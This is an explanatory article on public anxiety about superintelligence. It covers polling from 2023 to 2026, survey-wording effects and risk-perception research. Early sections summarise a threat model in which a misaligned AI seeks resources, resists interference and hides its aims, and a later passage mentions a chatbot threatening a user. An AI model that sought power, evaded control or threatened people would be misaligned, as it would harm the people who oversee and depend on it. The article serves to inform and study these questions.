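# Public Anxiety About Advanced AI and the Effects of Outreach and Dialogue

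## Superintelligence, public concern and the kinds of outreach

Public anxiety about advanced AI is the unease people outside the field feel about where AI may lead, especially the possibility that it could end or take control of human life. Researchers discussed that possibility for decades before most of the public heard of it. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and by autumn 2026 pollsters had found that most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Campaign groups, scientists, AI companies and governments now address the public on the subject, some to raise alarm and others to reassure. Whether open discussion of a danger makes people more or less afraid is an empirical question, and social scientists studied versions of this question for nuclear power and genetically modified food long before anyone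 asked it about AI.

### The feared outcome

Superintelligence means an AI system that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the exact threshold varies. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, defines it as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The group's press release for the petition used the lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks". People who sign the petition or answer a pollster may have quite different systems in mind.

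An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a horrific world war falls outside this definition if humanity could recover from it. A future in which people survive but machines make every important decision could qualify, and a survey question that mentions only extinction misses that case.

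The argument that makes people fear superintelligence has four steps, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) labels capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. First, companies build systems capable enough to threaten everyone. Second, some of these systems end up with goals that nobody intended, because developers shape a system through training and cannot simply write a goal into it. Third, a system with the wrong goal has reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. Fourth, people try to stop the system and fail because it is more capable than they are, and they get no second attempt. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adds that firms have strong incentives to build capable agents, and that a misaligned one may look attractive enough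 to deploy.

Others doubt this mainly because every step has to hold. Some expect engineers to find and correct bad goals in weaker systems first, and others deny that intelligence brings any drive for power. Carlsmith took the argument seriously, broke it into six premises with a probability for each, and in April 2021 estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Because the probabilities are multiplied, such an estimate depends heavily on the number given to each premise. Someone who gives each of six premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up just under 5%, while 90% for each gives 53%. Two readers who understand the argument equally well can therefore reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The product also leaves out disasters that could happen without all six premises being true.

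### Probability, concern, anxiety and salience

"Fear of AI" covers at least four things that a researcher can ask about. The first is how likely a person thinks the harm is. The second is concern, meaning whether she tells a pollster that a risk worries her, which she can do without feeling strong emotion. The third is anxiety, a lasting unease about a future threat. The fourth is salience, meaning how important she thinks the issue is compared with other problems.

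Maria, an invented survey respondent, is a bookkeeper. She tells a pollster that there is a 10% chance AI will wipe out humanity this century, a risk she would never accept on a flight, and says she is "very concerned". But she sleeps well, has not thought about AI for two weeks, and names the cost of housing as the country's most important problem. A newspaper could accurately count her among the worried, though a party strategist could reasonably ignore her concern. A year later, her employer buys software that does half her job. She now loses sleep over AI and considers it the most important problem, but her estimate of the extinction risk is still 10%.

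Researchers have found such gaps in real respondents, though they disagree about the size. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how large people judged a risk to be and how much they worried, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. He considered judging risk to be intellectual and worry to be emotional. In contrast, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found that among 122 professional risk analysts and 150 lay people, worry depended largely on probability judgments, and differences in worry largely accounted for how much action people wanted.

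Work on COVID-19 is just as mixed. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, an experiment with some 2,200 people, judged risk and worry were strongly correlated (0.81). But people who saw a positively framed scale rated death as slightly less likely than people who saw plain text (2.55 against 2.90 on average), with no significant difference in worry. The difference in worry only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so this is weak evidence that worry didn't change. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, respondents who thought infection more probable worried very slightly less, and the best predictor of their worry was the impact they expected the disease to have on individuals. Anxiety can also affect how people judge risk. According to *Psychological Factors Affecting Risk Perception of COVID-19*, anxious people pay more attention to threatening material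 and tend to see more risk as a result.

Sjöberg suggested that abstract hazards may differ in this respect from concrete ones that people can see or feel. Superintelligence is a very abstract hazard, so a wide gap between people's estimates of the risk and their feelings about it would not be surprising. However, none of these studies included questions about AI.

An issue's salience can change even when the issue itself hasn't. The political science site Good Authority points out that a very hot summer or a run of wildfires can push crime out of voters' minds. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, which captures what people think is going wrong but can miss what they value and think is going well. Others ask people to rate the importance of each issue on a list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in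 Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues.

### Who addresses the public, and what they want

Outreach is communication meant to change what an audience believes or does about AI risk. Outreach that aims to win converts is better called proselytising.

Much of the outreach consists of one-way warnings in open letters, articles, books and videos. Most come from campaign groups and worried researchers, who generally want the public to put pressure on governments and companies. The Future of Life Institute's petition, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". A message that describes a threat to make people act against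 it is called a fear appeal, and a petition at least gives them an action to take. Much of the research on fear appeals concerns efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works and that one can carry it out.

Dialogue is an exchange in which the audience can question, object and answer. A talk with ten minutes of questions barely qualifies. A debate puts an opponent on the stage, and a private conversation lets the listener object at any point. Authors, researchers, student societies and volunteers do most of this work, usually with the same aims as the people who write warnings, though some want only to be understood. Governments also have reasons to favour dialogue. In a debate in the House of Lords (2001), Lord Jenkin quoted an American witness's remark that dialogue "requires ears as well as voices", and argued that the "top-down, one-way" idea of public understanding of science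 had to give way to listening as well as informing.

Organised deliberation goes further by helping participants form an informed opinion. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Governments and universities run most such exercises to learn what the public would think if it had time to study the matter. A government may also want legitimacy for a decision it has to take anyway.

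Reassurance that the risk is small, or that competent people are managing it, comes mainly from AI laboratories, industry bodies and governments. Laboratories want customers, investment and permission to build, and officials want the public to stay calm. Some heads of laboratories warn of catastrophe and promise safety in the same speech. Journalists select and repeat all these messages, politicians respond to them, and friends pass them on. Researchers use the term "social amplification of risk" for cases where media, institutions and social groups make the public response to a hazard larger or smaller than its direct harm would suggest.

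Reduced fear is a good measure of successful outreach only if the fear was groundless. If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near Maria's 10%, a speaker who soothes her down to 1% has done her a disservice, and one who leaves her more worried may have done her a favour. The reverse is true if the chance is close to zero. Campaigners who believe the risk is high therefore regard a rise in concern as a success, while a company that believes it is close to zero regards the same rise as damage. A change in worry shows how the audience responded, but judging whether it was an improvement also requires an argument about the danger itself.

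### How researchers measure an effect

To measure a message's effect, a researcher needs to know what the audience would have answered without it. The easiest substitute is to ask the same people the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at an evening event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.

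A result like that shows a change, and because it happened within one evening, the event is the most likely cause. It does not show how the general public would respond. People who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title probably differ from those who stayed at home. Self-selection may also have continued during the event, because the analysis covers only the 89 people whose two questionnaires the researchers could match, which excludes anyone who left early. The sample is also small, and even a random sample of 89 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

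Over weeks or months, asking people how concerned they are before and after they read a warning is not enough to measure its effect, because other events can also change their answers. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning some people to read the warning and others, the control group, to read nothing or something unrelated. Suppose concern rises by 10 points among readers of the warning and by 4 points in the control group, because an alarming story broke that week. The effect of the warning is the difference, 6 points, since randomly assigned groups do not otherwise differ on average. Random assignment does not make the participants typical of the public, though, so results from volunteers may not apply to other people.

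It also does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that come from participants guessing what the researchers or the speaker want. Someone who has just read two pages on human extinction can guess which answer is wanted next, while the control group has had no such hint. Researchers can disguise the study's purpose, place the key question among others, or measure what people do, such as whether they write to a representative. They can also follow up weeks later, when the wish to please has faded.

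A later survey also shows whether an effect lasts. Many effects of persuasion shrink once people return to their usual reading and company, so a questionnaire given as they leave measures the effect at its peak. But some participants drop out before the follow-up, and if the bored or offended drop out first, self-selection biases the results again. Any study also has to measure the outcome it makes claims about. If an experiment raises Maria's estimate from 10% to 20%, that doesn't yet show any effect on her sleep or her vote.

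### The deficit model

Much outreach rests on the deficit model, which holds that people resist technology out of ignorance. On this view, people who know little science fear the unknown and believe false things about it, and facts correct both problems. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, attributed the model's popularity partly to scientists' training, which leads them to assume that everyone weighs evidence as they do, and partly to its convenience for policy, since it offers the same remedy for every controversy. Surveys in the 1980s classed most American adults as scientifically illiterate, and a call for more education followed.

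Social scientists came to treat the model as an error. Gregory, looking back on fifteen years of British policy, argued that the scientists were the ones who had much to learn about the media and the public. Nerlich (2017) asked the model's critics who was supposed to have held these views originally, and what evidence anyone had for attributing the views to them.

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), a pooled analysis of 193 national surveys from 40 countries, is the best test of the model's basic premise. After allowing for age, sex and education, people who scored one standard deviation higher on factual quizzes had attitudes that were on average 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable, a coefficient that accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The coefficient was 0.14 for science in general and about zero for genetically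 modified food, though knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to such food better than general scientific knowledge did.

The link between knowledge and approval is small but widespread. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found it in 143 of 144 countries, all but Morocco. Their quiz was crude (one item asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine), and like the earlier analysis, theirs is a correlation, so it can't show whether learning leads to approval or the reverse. They also cite studies in which the link disappears or reverses among conservatives and religious people, and one in which people who knew more about biofuels saw more risk in them. Simis and colleagues concede that knowledge often matters, though it tends to count for less than trust and prior convictions. A recent commentary, *The Evidence Against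 the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), argues that condemning the model outright stops people asking which kinds of information have an effect.

Applied to AI, the model predicts that people who learn more will fear less. Many campaigners believe the opposite, that ignorance produces complacency and the facts produce alarm. Both views depend on an agreed body of facts, which is hard to establish for superintelligence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common pick; random picks would have averaged 12.5% for each risk.

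## How many people are worried, and how the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% reported in headlines combines the first two groups. Al-Ahed News's *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

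### What Americans said in autumn 2026

The 73% includes people who fear different things. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News and YouGov found the same order when they interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Someone who fears that terrorists will use an AI-designed virus can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival, so the 73% is weak evidence of how many people accept the argument about misaligned systems.

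In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released on 8 October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

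How many people would go further and stop AI development depends on how the poll defines stopping. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that 48% of the more than 2,000 adults in a September Politico poll agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. A halt that lasts only until systems pass a safety check is much easier to support than giving up AI for good, especially for the many respondents who expect medical breakthroughs from it. If Politico offered only pausing or carrying on, as Landymore's account suggests, people who would rather slow down had to choose one of those.

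In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose careful AI development even when the alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the CBS News poll, however, most people said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans evidently want both to slow down and to stay ahead, and a poll that makes them choose between the two will hide that.

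Few people trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found similarly low trust in businesses in general, most of which use AI but don't develop it. In that poll, 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. But it is unclear whom the public would trust to set the rules. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

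### The trend since 2025

Quinnipiac has also asked repeatedly whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* reports that in March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% in September 2026, but a two-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

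So nearly all of the rise came before September's warnings from the heads of AI companies, and answers to this question changed little afterward. The warnings may still have changed opinion about extinction, since a person can come to fear the end of humanity without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Americans grew more worried about AI's effect on jobs, while their trust in its information barely changed. The share who trusted that information only some of the time or hardly ever was 75% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) and 76% in March 2026, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%,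 according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Gallup asked a different question and found a similar rise, with 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Worry about work and the expectation of harm rose together, which is consistent with the first driving the second but doesn't prove it.

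Pew Research Center has a longer series, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently. It opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may sound less alarming than "AI". Such a small change in wording is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

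Adding new questions to a survey can create the appearance of a trend. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears placed two fears about AI in its top ten for the first time. The fear that AI will harm politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and the fear that it will harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. But 2026 was the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about such fears, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey. The ranking therefore can't show whether Americans were less afraid in 2025.

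### Priority, probability and rank

The share of Americans who seem worried about extinction from AI ranges from about 70% to almost zero, depending on whether pollsters ask how much priority it should get, how likely it is, or how it ranks against other concerns.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that the world should make it a priority to prevent extinction from AI, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree without saying which other priority should give way, and without thinking extinction was likely. A voter who puts the chance at 10% could sensibly agree, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

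Far fewer people say extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). For the ABC/Post poll on 9–13 October, Ipsos instead asked 2,545 adults about the level of risk, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Politico's pollsters used a scale with more steps. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk was very small or zero. Words like "likely", "high" and "moderate" have no fixed meaning. One respondent may call a 5% chance of extinction moderate because the harm would be so great, while another may use the word for a 40% chance.

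When pollsters ask people to rank AI against other problems, concern almost disappears. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Since 27% thought it likely in total, only about 2% of voters held both views. Put differently, roughly one in thirteen of those who expected AI to end humanity also listed it among their two main issues. And about two-thirds of the voters who did list it did not call extinction likely, so they probably had something else in mind, such as jobs. (Rounding makes these last figures approximate.)

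Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem gives lower numbers still. In July 2026, 28% of 1,200 respondents named the government or poor leadership, and 12% named immigration. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup (2026) classed as "advancement of computers/technology", and that category never exceeded 1% in any month from January to July. Someone who fears losing her job to AI might have said "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that kind of answer in July.

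| What pollsters asked Americans | Source and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | YouGov, 2023 | 70% agreed |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| How great is the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity? | Landymore, September 2026 | about two-thirds at least "moderate" |
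| How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 33% high |
| Is human extinction because of AI likely? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| What are your top two issues? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, July 2026 | under 0.5% named technology |

(The questions are in shortened form, except that Quinnipiac's is nearly verbatim.)

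Jain's title suggests that a quarter of voters don't care whether humanity survives, but the poll can't distinguish this explanation from several others. With only two places on the list, a voter who can't pay the rent may put housing and prices first while still caring a great deal about extinction. She may also think that the danger is decades away, or that politicians can't do anything about it. Some respondents may never have thought about the question before and made up an answer on the spot.

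Salience does not seem to have risen much. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of AI risk, found that AI ranked low among public concerns in a survey of five countries. The Gallup and Jain figures predate the warnings of September 2026, so they could have missed a recent jump. But in a poll after the November midterms, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whom Mills (2026) quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Pew found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, but this is compatible with Buchanan's figure because Pew let them give any number of issues that rating.

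Data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, were a much livelier issue in the same election. Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on them, and the side opposing development won 40. Opponents' reasons were mostly local. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. At a panel covered by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw data centres. That is plausible, but a vote against a data centre is poor evidence of fear of superintelligence, because the voter may be worried about electricity bills instead.

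### How wording inflates or hides concern

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with any statement out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. It may have inflated the 70% in the YouGov poll. To measure it, a pollster can give a random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 70% of the first half agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 45% of the other half agree that it should not be. Nobody can consistently hold both views, so the two figures should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

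No such experiment accompanied the 2023 figure. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) gives a hint of how readily people agree with survey statements. Asked about AI in science and technology, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. This does not prove bias, because a technology can have both kinds of outcome. On a more clearly opposed pair of statements, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% that it would make life worse, but those figures do not require anyone to have agreed with both.

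Asking people to choose between two opposite answers avoids agreement bias, because there is no single statement to agree with. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good used this format, and 53% chose harm while 34% chose good. The public's gloomy view of AI in general is therefore not just a product of agreement bias, though the questions about extinction have not been tested this way.

Offering a middle answer also affects the results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in June. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, while 34% expected more good than harm in Quinnipiac's poll, which had no middle option. In the ABC/Post poll, 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad. A campaigner who quotes Pew's ratio of more than five concerned people to every excited one and a company that quotes the 42% can both be accurate, although Pew asked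 about feelings and the ABC/Post question was about the effect on society. Respondents to the ABC/Post poll were almost evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

"Somewhat concerned" is a very weak sign of anxiety. Quinnipiac asked about systems that do not exist yet and that "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who has never lost sleep over AI may still feel that "not so concerned" would be a careless answer. Without the somewhat concerned, the 73% falls to 38%, and even those who were very concerned did not report any distress. Roser infers from the result that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is reasonable, but the poll did not ask about belief directly. Landymore's headline says most Americans are "terrified", which goes much further than Politico's question about chances allows.

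Chapman's survey comes closer to measuring emotion, because it asks people whether they are afraid or very afraid. Even so, the most common fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%, and presumably few Americans lie awake worrying about them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator* and said he had no control over where AI was going. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but a pollster could count him as worried about either that or killer robots.

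Sampling is a separate problem from wording. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. As a warning, he cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Roser's rule would exclude the CBS News poll because YouGov's participants sign themselves up, although YouGov adjusts the sample to resemble the country. The poll's main results agree with Quinnipiac's, which is some reassurance.

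### Who worries more

Democrats now tend to be more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the ABC/Post poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In Pew's June poll, the gap was only seven points, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of catastrophe, but the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it.

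CBS News, by contrast, reported that views on AI did not closely follow party or age. The polls' questions differ too much to establish whether the partisan gap is growing, although the smallest gap comes from the earliest poll. A growing gap would be plausible, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and his supporters may worry less as a result.

The polls also differ on age. In the ABC/Post poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and the share hardly varied by age. This may be partly because there is little room for age groups to differ when 80% of people give the worried answer. The same poll did find an age gap on work, with Generation Z, the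 youngest adults, the most pessimistic about jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Expected job loss seems to matter more than either. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Income made less difference, at least in the ABC/Post poll, where majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. People who use AI are somewhat less afraid of it. In Chapman's survey, 46% of those who used it at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people less afraid, or people who are afraid of AI may avoid using it.

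### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. Because the question was about daily life, South Korea's low figure does not show that people there think superintelligence is safe. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

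AI probably ranks low among national problems outside the United States too. When Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most important problem, the most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that people's daily experiences strongly influence what they name. Few people have daily experience of superintelligence, so most of what people believe about it must come from what they read, watch and hear from others.

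## How fear of superintelligence forms

Nobody has experienced a superintelligence, so people's fear of one comes from indirect sources, such as descriptions of the danger, film scenes, news of smaller accidents and friends' reactions. Psychologists and sociologists learned how such fears form mainly by studying public reactions to nuclear power, chemicals and disease. Few have tested the same ideas on AI, and fewer still on superintelligence.

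### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why ordinary people and technical experts disagreed about which technologies were dangerous. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and professional risk assessors to rate thirty activities and technologies for overall risk. The participants also rated each one on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm is immediate or delayed. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, uses rating scales to measure how risky a hazard seems, then looks for the qualities that make it seem so.

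Many of these qualities go together. For instance, people who consider a hazard uncontrollable usually also expect it to kill many people at once. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described two dimensions that explain most of these patterns. A hazard ranks high on dread if people feel unable to control it, expect it to cause fatal catastrophes and did not choose to face it. It ranks high on unfamiliarity (Slovic's "unknown risk") if it is new, its harm is invisible or delayed, and scientists seem not to understand it. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity predicted these views less well.

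Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. The League's members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet lay people expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than almost anything else on the list. They were evidently thinking about what could happen in a very bad year. The experts mostly agreed with them about the qualities of each hazard, but their ratings of overall risk closely followed the number of annual deaths.

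Cars are at the other end of both dimensions. People choose to drive, feel in control, and know what a crash looks like. The League's members still ranked cars second for risk, so people can consider a hazard risky without dreading it much. Low dread may explain why people drive to work without unease even though they know that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Slovic's participants did not rate superintelligence, but the argument for fearing it suggests where it would fall.

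| Quality | Cars | Nuclear power | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people choose the risk? | Mostly | Mostly not | No |
| Can those at risk control it? | Drivers feel that they can | No | No, and loss of control is the feared outcome |
| How many could die at once? | A few | Possibly thousands | Possibly everyone |
| Can people see the harm coming? | Usually | No, because radiation is invisible | Perhaps not, if a system hides its aims |
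| How new is it? | Over a century old | A few decades old in the 1970s | Not yet built |
| Do scientists understand the risk? | Yes | Largely, though many people doubted it | They disagree |

By this measure, superintelligence is more extreme than nuclear power on both dimensions. Ordinary AI is much less extreme, since many people choose to use a chatbot every week and have come to no harm. A respondent who thinks of her chatbot when she hears "AI" may therefore place AI closer to cars.

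Dread alone does not determine how people rate AI risks. If it did, extinction would rank highest, but it came last of the five risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the October ABC/Post poll. Of the adults polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, 54% of greater economic inequality, and 33% of extinction. Many respondents probably took "high risk" to mean "likely", and an outcome can be dreadful without seeming likely. There is also some dispute about whether Slovic's dread dimension measures emotion at all. Much of it consists of ratings of how severe the consequences would be, so a high score may show that someone expects a catastrophe without showing that she is afraid.

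### Feelings and memories as shortcuts

Most people lack the knowledge to rate a technology's risks properly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which applies the psychometric approach to AI, acknowledges that lay people may have only a limited and fragmented understanding of how AI will affect society. They can still rate its risks, and psychologists have identified two shortcuts that help them.

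One way fear of superintelligence forms is through the affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it overall. The more they like it, the more useful and safe they tend to think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that researchers have found this inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across many technologies. This is odd because people would soon abandon a technology that was both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones still in use tend to be useful. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues told some participants that nuclear power had large benefits. Many then lowered their estimates of its risk, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

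The same pattern appears in the ABC/Post poll, where more Republicans than Democrats saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier and fewer saw a high risk of extinction. A general liking for AI would explain both answers, but so would loyalty to a president who calls the warnings a hoax. If the affect heuristic does apply to superintelligence, higher electricity bills or a lost job could make extinction seem more likely to people, even though neither is evidence about extinction. That would fit the CBS News finding that people who expected AI to take jobs were also gloomier about its other effects.

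The other shortcut is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often 41 causes of death occurred. The participants thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, but disease killed about fifteen times as many. Newspapers report plane crashes and murders but rarely a death from diabetes, and people's estimates tended to follow the amount of coverage.

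People can judge how likely an event is by how easily they remember examples of it or imagine it happening. Hacking has many memorable examples, which may partly explain why 73% saw a high risk of it. Extinction has none, which should make it seem unlikely, but a vivid story makes it much easier to imagine. During the controversy over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, one observer complained that the scarier a scenario was, the more publicity it received, until many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A reader who has seen a film in which a machine hunts down the last humans can picture that scene when a scientist mentions extinction, even if the scientist means a quiet loss of control over companies and governments.

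### Fear without experience

A child can come to fear dogs because one bit her, because she saw her mother recoil from one, or because her father told her they bite. The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed these three routes in 1977, and they are the core of fear-acquisition theory. Later theorists added fears that people seem to have without learning. Li and Huang applied an integrated version of the theory in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety* (2020). They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers group together as a theory predicts, and identified four pathways to AI anxiety, each with two kinds of worry.

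Superintelligence has not harmed anyone, so people can learn to fear it through only two of Rachman's routes, seeing others' alarm or hearing what others tell them. Experience with weaker systems may substitute for direct experience, for example when a chatbot threatens a user or an employer replaces a worker with software. Li and Huang's results are less informative about how any particular person became afraid. Worries that group together in a survey may have a common origin, but the same grouping could arise because some people worry more about everything. To observe the learning itself, researchers would have to follow people over time or expose them to a message.

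A later study, *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025), divides AI anxiety differently. It measured nine dimensions among 1,151 adults, including general unease about AI, anxiety about interacting with it and fear of losing a job to it. Two people with the same total score could therefore fear different things, and only one of them might fear superintelligence.

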